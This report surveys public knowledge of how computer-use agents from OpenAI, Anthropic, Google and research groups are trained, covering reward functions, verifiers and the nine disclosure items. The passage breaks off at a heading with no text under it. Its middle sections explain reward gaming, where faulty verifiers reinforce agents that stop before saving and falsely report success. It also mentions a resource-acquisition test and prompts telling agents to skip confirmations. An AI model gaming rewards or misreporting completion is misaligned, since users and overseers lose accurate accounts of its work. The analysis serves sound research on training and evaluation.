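# What is publicly known about how commercial computer-use agents are trained

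## What a computer-use agent is and what an account of its training would contain

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates programs as a person does, by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It can therefore use software that has no programming interface, such as an old booking website or a desktop accounting package. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon have each released one commercially. These companies publish test scores for their products in some detail, but far less about how they trained the agents, and least of all about the reward, the score that training uses to favour some attempts at a task over others.

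### Products on sale in late 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, a web agent that ran on a purpose-built model introduced in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). As of late 2026, vendors mostly sell computer use as one ability of a general-purpose model. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements and offers the models through ChatGPT Work, the coding product Codex and the company's API, which lets developers' own programs call a model. A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out in October, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it chiefly as a model for computer use. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports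 that OpenAI's own example of a task for Terra is reading incoming invoices and typing the details into accounting software.

Anthropic sells computer use to developers as a set of tools for its Claude models. Its *Computer use tool* documents these tools with examples that run on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also offers computer use to other customers through its apps. Its *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser inside the desktop app that Claude operates while the user keeps working. A separate product, Claude in Chrome, works in Google's browser. Anthropic is phasing out the Cowork name, and its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announces the merger of Cowork and chat on the Pro and Max plans.

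Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026 (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Until then, developers had needed a separate Gemini 2.5 model (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer*). Google released the feature to consumers on 19 November, in the Gemini app for Mac. It requires a paid plan and is open only to users in the United States (Appleosophy, 2026, *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use*). Amazon's agent, Nova Act, works in a web browser. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier and Omni, to concentrate on a single new one.

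Training has become harder to trace as developers have moved from dedicated computer-use models to general ones. A developer could have described the training of the 2025 Operator model as one project. With a general model, practice on screens is only one part of the training, so a statement about how the company trained the model may have nothing to do with computer use.

### The operating loop

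Suppose a user types, "Move my hotel arrival from 12 May to 14 May." OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a loop that would handle this request roughly as follows.

1. An application sends the task to the model and declares that mouse and keyboard actions are available.
2. The model requests a screenshot, and the application returns a picture of the booking page.
3. The model proposes an action, say a left click at the pixel position of the arrival-date field.
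4. The application performs the click, takes a new screenshot, which now shows an open calendar, and sends it back.
5. The model proposes a click on the 14th, then one on "Save", and so on until it returns a written answer in place of an action.

The model outputs a description of an action, such as a click, and ordinary software carries it out. Engineers call that software, together with the model's prompts and step limits, the harness. Anthropic describes nearly the same cycle as OpenAI and calls it the "agent loop". Its sample code stops after ten rounds if the model has not finished. Both companies let the model propose several actions in one turn. Anthropic tells developers to stop at the first action that fails, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For example, if a click misses the date field, the date gets typed somewhere else. In its current documentation, OpenAI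 recommends a variant for GPT-6 Astra in which the model writes short scripts that do the clicking.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting actions, whether or not the hotel now expects the guest on 14 May. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to check after each step. Whether an agent checks without being prompted depends partly on how it was trained.

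### Two ways to train on the booking form

A model first goes through long training on large general datasets. Everything after that is post-training, and two kinds of it matter here.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce examples. A person changes the arrival date while software records each screen and the action that followed it. Training then adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the action the person took at each screen, from the booking page to the calendar to the "Save" button. A developer can also record another model doing such tasks and train on that. This is a form of distillation, and it can pass on habits that the other model acquired in quite different ways.

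Imitation shows the model what to do on each recorded screen, but it helps much less with screens the demonstrator never reached. If the agent misclicks and the calendar jumps to June, the recordings show how to get back only if a demonstrator made the same mistake. Imitation also doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, so a demonstration in which the person forgot to save counts as much as a good one unless someone filters it out.

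In reinforcement learning, the agent tries a task many times in a training environment, which is a real or simulated website, application or desktop set aside for practice. Each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model to act more as it did in the attempts that scored higher.

A policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the task $x$ and everything the model has seen and done so far. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

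A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, every screen $o$ and every action $a$ in order:

$$\tau = (x, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T)$$

A reward function assigns that record a single number, the reward $R(\tau)$. The verifier is the program, model or person that supplies this number by judging whether the agent completed the task.

Reinforcement learning changes $\theta$ so as to raise the expected reward, the average over the tasks in training and over the trajectories that the policy produces on them:

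$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ \tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

If the reward is 1 for a moved booking and 0 for anything else, and the agent succeeds in 30 attempts out of 100, the estimated expected reward is 0.3. Training that lifts it to 0.8 has made the successful sequences of clicks more common. (Open systems publish both their reward functions and the arithmetic that turns scores into changes of weights.)

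A single score for a whole attempt gives little information about which of fifteen clicks went wrong. But it leaves the agent free to find approaches that no demonstrator used, such as typing a date instead of searching for it in the calendar. The agent may also find a way to score well without doing the task. Developers can combine the two methods, starting with imitation, because an agent that never succeeds scores 0 on every attempt, so there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

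### Three rewards for one form

The formula does not specify where $R$ comes from. For the hotel task, it could come from a program, another AI model or a person. The program would check the booking system's database after the agent stops and return 1 if the arrival date is 14 May. The model would review the screenshots and judge whether the agent did the job. The person would watch a recording and give a mark. The table shows how each would score four invented attempts.

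| Attempt | Database check | Model judging screenshots | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the date and saves | 1 | 1 | High |
| Picks 14 May, never saves, reports success | 0 | Often 1, since the form shows 14 May | Low, if the rater spots the missing save |
| Changes the date, saves, and accepts a paid room upgrade on the way | 1 | Uncertain: the charge is one small line on one screen | Low, if the rater spots the charge |
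| Stops before saving and asks for approval | 0 | Depends on the judge's instructions | High or low, by the rater's taste |

The database check is hard to fool about what it covers. An unsaved form earns no reward however finished it looks, so training pushes the agent to follow through to a real change. But the agent loses no reward for anything outside the check, such as the upgrade in the third row, and it would lose none for cancelling the booking and making a new one at a higher price. A better check would compare the whole record before and after, which requires somebody to anticipate what might go wrong. The method also needs access to the database, which in practice limits it to sites the developer built or controls.

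The main advantage of using a model to judge screenshots is that it can work on any website, including live ones. However, it rewards screenshots that make the task look complete. If it mistakes a filled-in form for a saved one, the agent can receive full reward by stopping before it saves, and training will make early stopping more common. The judge's errors are then no longer random noise in the scores, because training shifts the agent towards behaviour that triggers them.

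Human raters can penalise things no rule covers, such as an unwanted upgrade. But they are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and they can judge only what they see. A rater who reads the agent's closing message and skips the recording will favour agents that write reassuring messages.

The choice of reward matters even to people who never train a model, because it affects which shortcuts an agent learns, when it treats a job as finished and whether it asks before doing something irreversible. The fourth row of the table needs particular care. If the reward comes from a plain database check and nobody is there to answer, an agent that pauses for approval fails every time, and training will remove the habit unless the developer adds a simulated user or a separate reward for asking. OpenAI says in its 2025 post that it trained its model to seek confirmation before steps with outside effects,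 such as submitting an order. But the same post includes a prompt for an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop operating system, with the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." The test requires the agent to skip confirmations that the product requires. A customer would want to know how the company resolved this conflict in its rewards, which a benchmark score cannot show.

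### Announcements and accounts

The companies mostly publish capability announcements, which describe what a system can do. A training account describes how the company made the system: the data, environments, reward, algorithm and scale. The two often appear on the same page, so a reader can easily mistake a capability announcement for a training account.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post of September 2026, reports the model's capabilities carefully. It gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the figures include partial credit and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. On training, the post credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which could describe almost any procedure.

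The training method can't be inferred from the score, because many different procedures could have produced the same seven-point gain. OpenAI may have collected more demonstrations, run more reinforcement learning, written better verifiers or started from a base model with sharper vision. The post also reports a rise from 76.9% to 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen. Improvement at this probably explains part of the seven-point gain, but it could have come from either imitation or reinforcement learning. Scores can also change without further training. OpenAI observed in 2025 that its agent's success rate on OSWorld rose when the test allowed more steps, and the Astra post attributes part of the new model's speed to an updated harness.

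Some published statements mention training without explaining how the agent was trained. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statements that Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that other models had a significant role in supervising the training for the first time. The first statement is about the scale of training for the whole model, not its computer use. The second could mean that models scored attempts, filtered data or monitored the run for problems, and only scoring attempts concerns the reward. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.4 "includes new training for this kind of work", and Anthropic says that it has trained Claude to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in a web page or document. Both statements give the purpose of the training but not the method. Google's *Let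 Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* tells users that they can watch each step, pause the agent and approve key actions, but it doesn't mention training.

Developer documentation can also be mistaken for evidence about training. In a demonstration program from OpenAI, the agent fills in a fictional reservation and asks for approval, and the program then checks the saved fields. An application runs this check on a finished model, so it does not show what OpenAI rewarded in training, even though it closely resembles the database reward described above.

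### The nine-item checklist

A usable account of training would cover nine items. They apply to both closed products and open systems, so a reader can compare the two and see what information is missing.

1. Base model. Which model did the developer start from, and what could it already do with screens?
2. Demonstrations and their source. Did the developer use recorded examples, how many, and did they come from paid workers, from customers or from another model? The last case is distillation, and the account should name the other model.
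3. Training environments. Where did the agent practise: on live websites, on copies of them, or on simulated desktops? A copy of a hotel site can expose its database to a verifier, while a live one generally cannot.
4. Source of tasks. Who wrote "move the arrival to 14 May", and the thousands of requests like it? People, models and logs of real use yield different mixtures, and an agent gets better at what it practises.
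5. Reward and verifier. What exactly earned a score, who or what judged it, and how often was the judge wrong? Partial credit, penalties for extra steps and any reward for asking first belong here too.
6. Algorithm. By what rule did scores change the weights? The phrase "reinforcement learning" covers a family of methods, and companies use the words "trained with reinforcement learning" in more than one sense.
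7. Scale. How many tasks, attempts and environments did training involve, and how much computation? A few hundred attempts and several million are different undertakings.
8. Safety training. How did the developer teach the agent to refuse harmful tasks, to ignore instructions planted on a page and to confirm before acting, and did this happen within the main reinforcement learning or apart from it?
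9. Overlap between training tasks and tests. Did the agent practise on the benchmark's own applications, or on tasks modelled on the benchmark's? An agent that has rehearsed on the very booking site used in a test may score well there and still fail on the next hotel's.

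## Open systems whose reward functions are published

Some research groups publish the programs or rules that scored their computer-use agents in training. One of the fullest accounts is *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026), from the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen team. It describes CUA-Gym, a collection of 32,112 training items across 110 environments. The paper prints whole reward programs and lists the settings of the training runs, so most of the nine-item checklist can be filled in.

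### How CUA-Gym makes a training item

A training item consists of an instruction, a starting state for the computer and a reward function, which is a short Python program. The environments are 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites, modelled on services such as Gmail, Jira and Salesforce. The team built imitations because live sites require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset between attempts. A program can load a chosen starting state into each imitation, such as a full inbox, and later read exactly what changed. A reward function can therefore inspect the site's records, as the database check did for the hotel booking.

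AI coding agents do most of the writing. One agent, the Generator, writes a script that creates the starting state and another that creates the "golden" state, which a correct solution would produce. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward program. It can read the task and inspect both states, but it can't see the Generator's scripts. Wang and colleagues split the work because an agent that does both jobs tends to write a reward that checks for the steps it used to construct the states instead of checking whether the task was completed.

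A supervising program accepts an item only if both scripts run without errors, the golden state scores exactly 1, the starting state scores exactly 0, and the reward program avoids a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points for a file's existence without checking its contents. If the two agents can't meet these conditions in five rounds, the item is dropped.

These conditions test the reward on a finished task and an untouched one, but most real attempts end between the two, so the team added two filters. First, a panel of language models from different families voted on each item and rejected about 3,100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the remaining tasks, and both the reward program and a model looking at the final screenshot scored its attempts. If the two scores disagreed, the team sent the item back for repair. If Claude never scored anything on an item, the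 team removed it as probably unsolvable. This stage removed another 1,278 items. The collection therefore leaves out any task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't do at all, even if the task was possible.

### What one reward program checks

In one of the printed examples, column A of a spreadsheet holds five employee IDs (42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15), and the agent has to fill column B with formulas that use the TEXT function to pad the IDs with zeros to five digits. The reward program gives 0.4 for a correct formula in the first cell, up to 0.3 for the other four cells and up to 0.3 for formulas that point to the right rows. An agent that fills in the first three cells and stops would get 0.73.

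Anyone can read the code and look for mistakes it would miss. It searches for five zeros in a row, so a formula with six zeros, which produces six-digit IDs, also scores 1. It doesn't check the values in column A, so an agent that damaged the original IDs would lose no points. The program also presses Ctrl+S before it checks anything, so an agent that doesn't save can still get full marks, whereas an unsaved form on the hotel site scores nothing. The six-zero formula is probably rare. The automatic save could matter more, because its code covers LibreOffice's spreadsheet, word processor and slides. If other reward programs in the collection use it too, training on those tasks gives the agent no reason to learn to save.

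Wang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. Their rewards depend only on the final state, so a destructive sequence of actions gets the same reward as a clean edit if both end in the same state. They also say that some checks may be too loose.

The rewards can also affect whether an agent asks the user before acting. The CUA-Gym agent has an action for requesting clarification, but the team used it only in evaluation, so the agent got no practice in asking during reinforcement learning.

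### How the scores change the model

The team started from two open Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They first distilled Claude Sonnet 4.6 into these models by fine-tuning them on 3,578 of its successful trajectories, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the training items.

The algorithm is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). For each task the model makes a group of $G = 16$ attempts, and the reward program gives attempt $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

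$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If all sixteen attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task in that round. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_i\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right), \qquad \rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau_i)}\right)^{1/|\tau_i|}$$

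The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the probability of attempt $\tau_i$ under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. The exponent adjusts for the attempt's length $|\tau_i|$. Training pushes the ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. Clipping, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, means that moving the ratio more than 20% in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective any further, which keeps one batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

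The formula for the advantage in the paper's main text divides by $\sigma$, but according to an appendix, the actual runs only subtracted the mean. The team left out the division because it magnifies noise when nearly all attempts in a group get similar scores. So even with a paper this open, someone who read only the main text would implement a somewhat different algorithm.

A full run has 1,000 updates, each using 128 tasks with 16 attempts per task, for a total of about two million attempts. Each run took roughly five days, on 192 GPUs for the smaller model and 512 for the larger, with 2,000 virtual machines available for the agents to practise on.

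On OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. Fine-tuning on Claude's trajectories seems to have contributed little to these gains. The smaller model scored about 53% after that stage, slightly below where it started, so its gain came from reinforcement learning.

Each of the largest training runs was done only once, so the exact size of the gains is somewhat uncertain. Scores also vary between tests of the same model. In *SoftwareGym* (October 2026), a paper on synthesised practice software, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro scored 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5% in three runs on the same 244 OSWorld tasks. The CUA-Gym gains of 7.6 and 10.4 points are well above that 4.1-point spread. On WebArena, a browser benchmark whose sites are not among the 94 imitations, the gains were only 3.7 and 2.0 points.

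Overlap between training and test may explain some of the difference. The agents practised on OSWorld's own virtual machines and some of the same applications, including LibreOffice Calc and VS Code, although the tasks were new. Some of the improvement on OSWorld-Verified could come from familiarity with those programs.

The agents also learned to issue more actions per turn, although no reward program explicitly rewarded this. The smaller model issued about one action per turn at the start of reinforcement learning and between 1.4 and 1.9 by the end, which shortened its trajectories by 33–45%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 100 turns per attempt, which in effect became part of the reward because attempts that ran out of turns tended to score lower.

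### One update with numbers

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to move the hotel booking. Two save the new date and six fail. In one of the six failures, the model picks the right date but never presses "Save". With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. If the verifier wrongly scores the unsaved form as a success, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

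| Attempt | Advantage, correct verifier | Advantage, one failure wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two real successes | +1.73 each | +1.29 each |
| The unsaved form | -0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other failures | -0.58 each | -0.77 each |

Training makes the unsaved attempt less likely if the verifier is correct, but the mistaken verifier reinforces it as strongly as the two real bookings, whose advantage drops by a quarter. The algorithm receives only the scores, so it can't distinguish the three. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$, as CUA-Gym did, doesn't help, because the mistaken verifier still raises the unsaved attempt's advantage from -0.25 to +0.625.

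The damage can grow over later rounds. Stopping before "Save" takes fewer clicks than finishing the job, so the agent may do it more reliably. Suppose that in a later group of eight attempts, two succeed, four stop at the unsaved form and two fail in other ways. If the verifier passes all four unsaved forms, the mean reward is 0.75. The developer's training chart would show the success rate tripling to 75%, while the real rate is still 25%.

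The opposite mistake, rejecting a real success, is usually less harmful. If the verifier misses one of the two original successes, that attempt gets -0.38 and the other gets +2.65. As long as the misses are random, real successes still earn more on average than failures, so the agent learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. A verifier that consistently rejects one kind of correct behaviour does more harm, because training removes that behaviour.

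### How often verifiers are wrong

Microsoft researchers have measured these errors for verifiers that judge screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier and CUAVerifierBench, a set of trajectories that people have labelled as successes or failures.

The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria for the task, before seeing the agent's attempt, because models that write criteria and score in one step tend to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, so that it doesn't miss a brief error message in the middle of a long attempt. A separate pass checks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an added warranty. The verifier produces two scores. The process score, between 0 and 1, rates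 how well the agent worked and doesn't penalise it for obstacles like a sold-out product. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark consists of trajectories from Microsoft's small web agent Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 trajectories, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares the Universal Verifier's outcome judgements with those of two older judges, the WebVoyager benchmark's judge and WebJudge. Each cell gives the result on Microsoft's set, then on Browserbase's. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

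| Verifier | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge (GPT-5.2) | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

On the Browserbase set, pairs of human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, so the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

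The 8% is the better guide to how the verifier would do elsewhere, since the team refined it against Microsoft's own set. Even that figure may make the verifier look better than it is, because the Browserbase annotators saw its list of criteria while they judged, which probably pulled their verdicts towards its own. Human labels can also depend on the guidelines used. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that annotators for another benchmark had marked as successes, they counted 8 as failures under their own guidelines.

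In the hotel example, two of the eight attempts succeeded and six failed. At the Browserbase rates, the old WebVoyager judge would on average pass 3.6 of the failures and 1.8 of the successes, so about two thirds of the attempts it rewarded would be failures. The Universal Verifier would pass about 0.5 failures and 1.4 successes, reducing that share to roughly a quarter. That is far better, but training would still reinforce a fair number of failures on hard tasks. Fara-7B also had no opportunity to learn what kinds of failure this verifier passes. An agent trained against it would have that opportunity, so the verifier's error rate could rise during training.

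Reward programs make mistakes too. *VeriCUA* (October 2026) reports that automatically generated checks wrongly passed 16.9% of failed attempts on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, 25.9% on OSWorld and 21.7% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. A model also generates CUA-Gym's reward programs, but they pass through more filters, so their error rate may well be lower. VeriCUA's own method inspects the application before writing its checks and can leave a case undecided. It wrongly passed 7.7% on AndroidWorld and decided 82% of cases. A developer can count the undecided cases as failures, which loses some real successes but adds no false successes.

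### Systems that mix imitation and reinforcement learning

ComputerRL (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, relies much more on imitation than CUA-Gym does. The researchers collected tasks by hand, each with a program that checks the result, and had several closed-source language models attempt them. For tasks that none of these models solved, they picked a model at random from a pool for each step, which sometimes produced a solution. They then fine-tuned two open models, with 9 and 14 billion parameters, on the successful trajectories.

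In the next stage, an action gets a reward of 1 if the checking program passes the attempt and the action is correctly formatted and "substantially contributes to the solution", and 0 otherwise. The team doesn't estimate which actions mattered most. They compute advantages over all the steps of all attempts at the same task, including the division by the standard deviation. The algorithm is a version of GRPO, which is related to GSPO and predates it.

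Progress stalled after a few hundred updates. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had been falling. This is a problem for any method that compares attempts within a group, because similar attempts tend to score alike and the advantages shrink towards zero. Lai and colleagues first tried looser clipping, which slowed the fall in entropy but also slowed learning. They then went back to imitation for a while, a solution they call Entropulse. They had kept the successful attempts that many versions of the model made throughout the first round of reinforcement learning, and they fine-tuned on a random selection of these. This restored some variety, and a second round of reinforcement learning could make progress again.

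The paper reports the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on OSWorld after each stage:

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% |
| Imitation of other models | 31.9% |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Entropulse | 41.5% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

Imitation accounts for a little more than half of the total gain. The 9-billion-parameter model reached 48.1% on OSWorld and 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified. These agents could also control the applications by calling functions that a language model had written, so the scores do not measure screen use alone. In a separate test with GPT-4o, adding such functions raised the score from 11.2% to 26.2% without any training.

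ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 mixes training methods further. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), training starts from ByteDance's Seed1.6 model and cycles through continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the first demonstrations came from people who installed recording software on their own computers and thought aloud as they worked. After each cycle, the newest model generates more trajectories, and a validation function scores each one 1 or 0. Those scored 1 join the fine-tuning data, and the rest go into continued pre-training. Fine-tuning therefore passes on behaviour that earlier reinforcement learning produced. The reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable results, run in Windows, Ubuntu and Android virtual machines. Its algorithm is PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. UI-TARS-2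 scored 47.5% on OSWorld.

More recipes appeared in July 2026. *SCALECUA* (2026) trains three open models with GRPO on automatically generated tasks. It sets different upper and lower clipping limits and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version, a penalty that CUA-Gym switched off. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trains and tests its desktop agent in a harness that also provides a command line and a file editor. The agent can edit a file without opening the application, so its training differs from training with mouse and keyboard alone.

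### Agents trained on demonstrations alone

Fara-7B, the agent behind the verifier benchmark, learned from demonstrations. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes 145,000 trajectories that software generated at a cost of about $1 each. Language models proposed tasks based on real web pages, and a team of AI agents attempted them in a browser. Other models, the verifiers, then judged the results, and only the attempts they accepted went into supervised fine-tuning. Few attempts at hard tasks passed. For flight bookings, 84% of attempts failed partway, and the verifiers accepted only 3%.

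By copying the demonstrations, Fara-7B also learned when to stop. The agents that generated them had to halt at "critical points", such as just before a purchase or before entering personal data, unless a simulated user gave permission. Awadallah and colleagues note that Fara-7B has therefore seen little of what comes after such a point and may behave unpredictably there.

How good Fara-7B is depends on who judges. Rosset and colleagues scored the same attempts with each benchmark's own verifier and with the Universal Verifier:

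| Benchmark | Own verifier | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% |

The Universal Verifier misses about three in ten real successes, so the success rates it gives are probably too low. If its error rates were the same on WebVoyager as on CUAVerifierBench, Fara-7B's true success rate on WebVoyager would be around 50%. That is well below 74.6%, but still respectable for a model small enough to run on a user's device.

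OpenCUA is a larger example, which Wang and colleagues group with datasets that provide trajectories to imitate but no outcome rewards. They list its 32-billion-parameter version at 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified and its 72-billion-parameter version at 45.0%. Microsoft has also stayed with imitation. *Fara-1.5*, published in June 2026, describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models on trajectories that passed three verifiers, with some extra data on related skills and on refusing unsafe requests.

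### What two working routes imply

A developer can build a useful agent without running any reinforcement learning of its own, so a product's competence alone doesn't show how it was made. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. The CUA-Gym models score far higher than OpenCUA, but differences in the starting models could explain much of the gap. The smaller Qwen3.5 model scored 54.5% before CUA-Gym's training began, which was already higher than the score of OpenCUA's larger version.

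Comparisons within a single project are more informative. Reinforcement learning raised ComputerRL's 14-billion-parameter model from 31.9% to 45.8%, with the Entropulse stage in between, and CUA-Gym's smaller model from about 53% to 62.1%. Both gains came on top of the earlier imitation, but they do not show that imitation had reached its limit, because neither team used the same amount of computing to collect more demonstrations and train on them.

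Reinforcement learning may still shape some of the behaviour of an agent trained only on demonstrations, because those demonstrations often come from other models, which developers may have trained with rewards.

Verifier errors also affect both methods. When a verifier filters demonstrations and wrongly passes an unsaved form, the student learns to copy that mistake. The share of such mistakes is fixed once the dataset is complete, and a developer can find and remove them before training. But in reinforcement learning, the agent keeps producing new attempts, and it produces more of whatever the verifier wrongly rewards.

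## OpenAI's Operator and its successors

OpenAI used both imitation and reinforcement learning to train Operator, the web agent it launched in January 2025. The official description of that training is two paragraphs in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a document mostly about safety tests.

### Two paragraphs on training

According to OpenAI, supervised learning on specialized data taught Operator's model to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. OpenAI says it used selected public data, mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls, and datasets in which human trainers demonstrated tasks on a computer.

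This division is plausible, because demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a misclick. But neither the card nor the launch post gives scores for the model between the two stages, so outsiders can't check how much each stage contributed. In ComputerRL, where such scores exist, imitation accounted for a little more than half of the gain.

It is also unclear how much of the reinforcement learning involved screens. OpenAI describes the model as combining GPT-4o's vision with "advanced reasoning through reinforcement learning", and a model can practise reasoning on mathematics or code without using a screen. But OpenAI presents reinforcement learning as part of how the model learned to use a computer, so some of it presumably involved screens.

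OpenAI also doesn't say which data it used at which stage, but at least one press report makes a claim about it. The Decoder's *Nova Act is Amazon's foray into agentic AI that navigates your browser* (2025) mentions in passing that OpenAI's model "used reinforcement learning on web data". The system card mentions both reinforcement learning and web crawls but doesn't connect them. A web crawl is a store of saved pages. A model can learn from it what a date field looks like, but to practise as an agent it needs to click on the field and see what happens, which a crawl doesn't allow. Someone who read only the article might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had disclosed where Operator practised.

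The table takes the system card and the launch post through the nine-item checklist.

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed at launch |
|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o |
| Demonstrations and their source | Human trainers; no number given |
| Training environments | Not stated |
| Source of tasks | Not stated |
| Reward and verifier | Not stated |
| Algorithm | "Reinforcement learning", with no specific method |
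| Scale | Not stated |
| Safety training | Refusals, confirmations and resistance to planted instructions; method not stated |
| Overlap with tests | Not stated |

In its launch post for Operator, OpenAI reports that the model completed an editing task in an online HTML editor in only 4 of 10 attempts, and explains that it struggles with interfaces it hasn't interacted with much in training. This suggests that the model interacted with software during training, and with some kinds far more than others.

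Operator also had trouble reproducing long random strings. In a test of whether it could acquire resources by itself, it created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, against 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that the agent almost always read wallet addresses and passwords for online services off the screen and retyped them, with mistakes, instead of copying and pasting. If Operator had practised many tasks of this kind, with a reward that checked the string, it would probably have learned to copy and paste. The example OSWorld prompt in the launch post advises the model to do so if typos are a concern, so the prompt may have made up for some of what training had left out.

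In March 2025 OpenAI made the model available to developers and added a section to the system card on the new risks. It did not change the two paragraphs on training.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI was much more precise about results. Its launch post compares the model with the best earlier agents and, on two of the three benchmarks, with people:

| Benchmark | Operator's model | Best earlier agent | People |
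|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena (imitation websites) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 87.0% | 87.0% | Not given |

The model clearly led only on desktop tasks. On the two browser benchmarks, it roughly matched agents built only for the web, although it used the more general interface of screen, mouse and keyboard. Its WebVoyager score may depend heavily on the judge, since Fara-7B's score on that benchmark fell by about half when Microsoft's researchers used a stricter judge. Google and Browserbase have also published measurements of OpenAI's model.

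For the system card, OpenAI also ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled expected use, such as shopping and managing email, and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious: the agent sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food. With so few prompts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

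OpenAI ran this test on a version without the safety measures, so the result isn't the product's error rate. OpenAI estimates that these measures, mainly asking the user for confirmation, reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the finished model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. This recall rate reflects missed confirmations but not unnecessary ones, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

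### The move to o3 and ChatGPT agent

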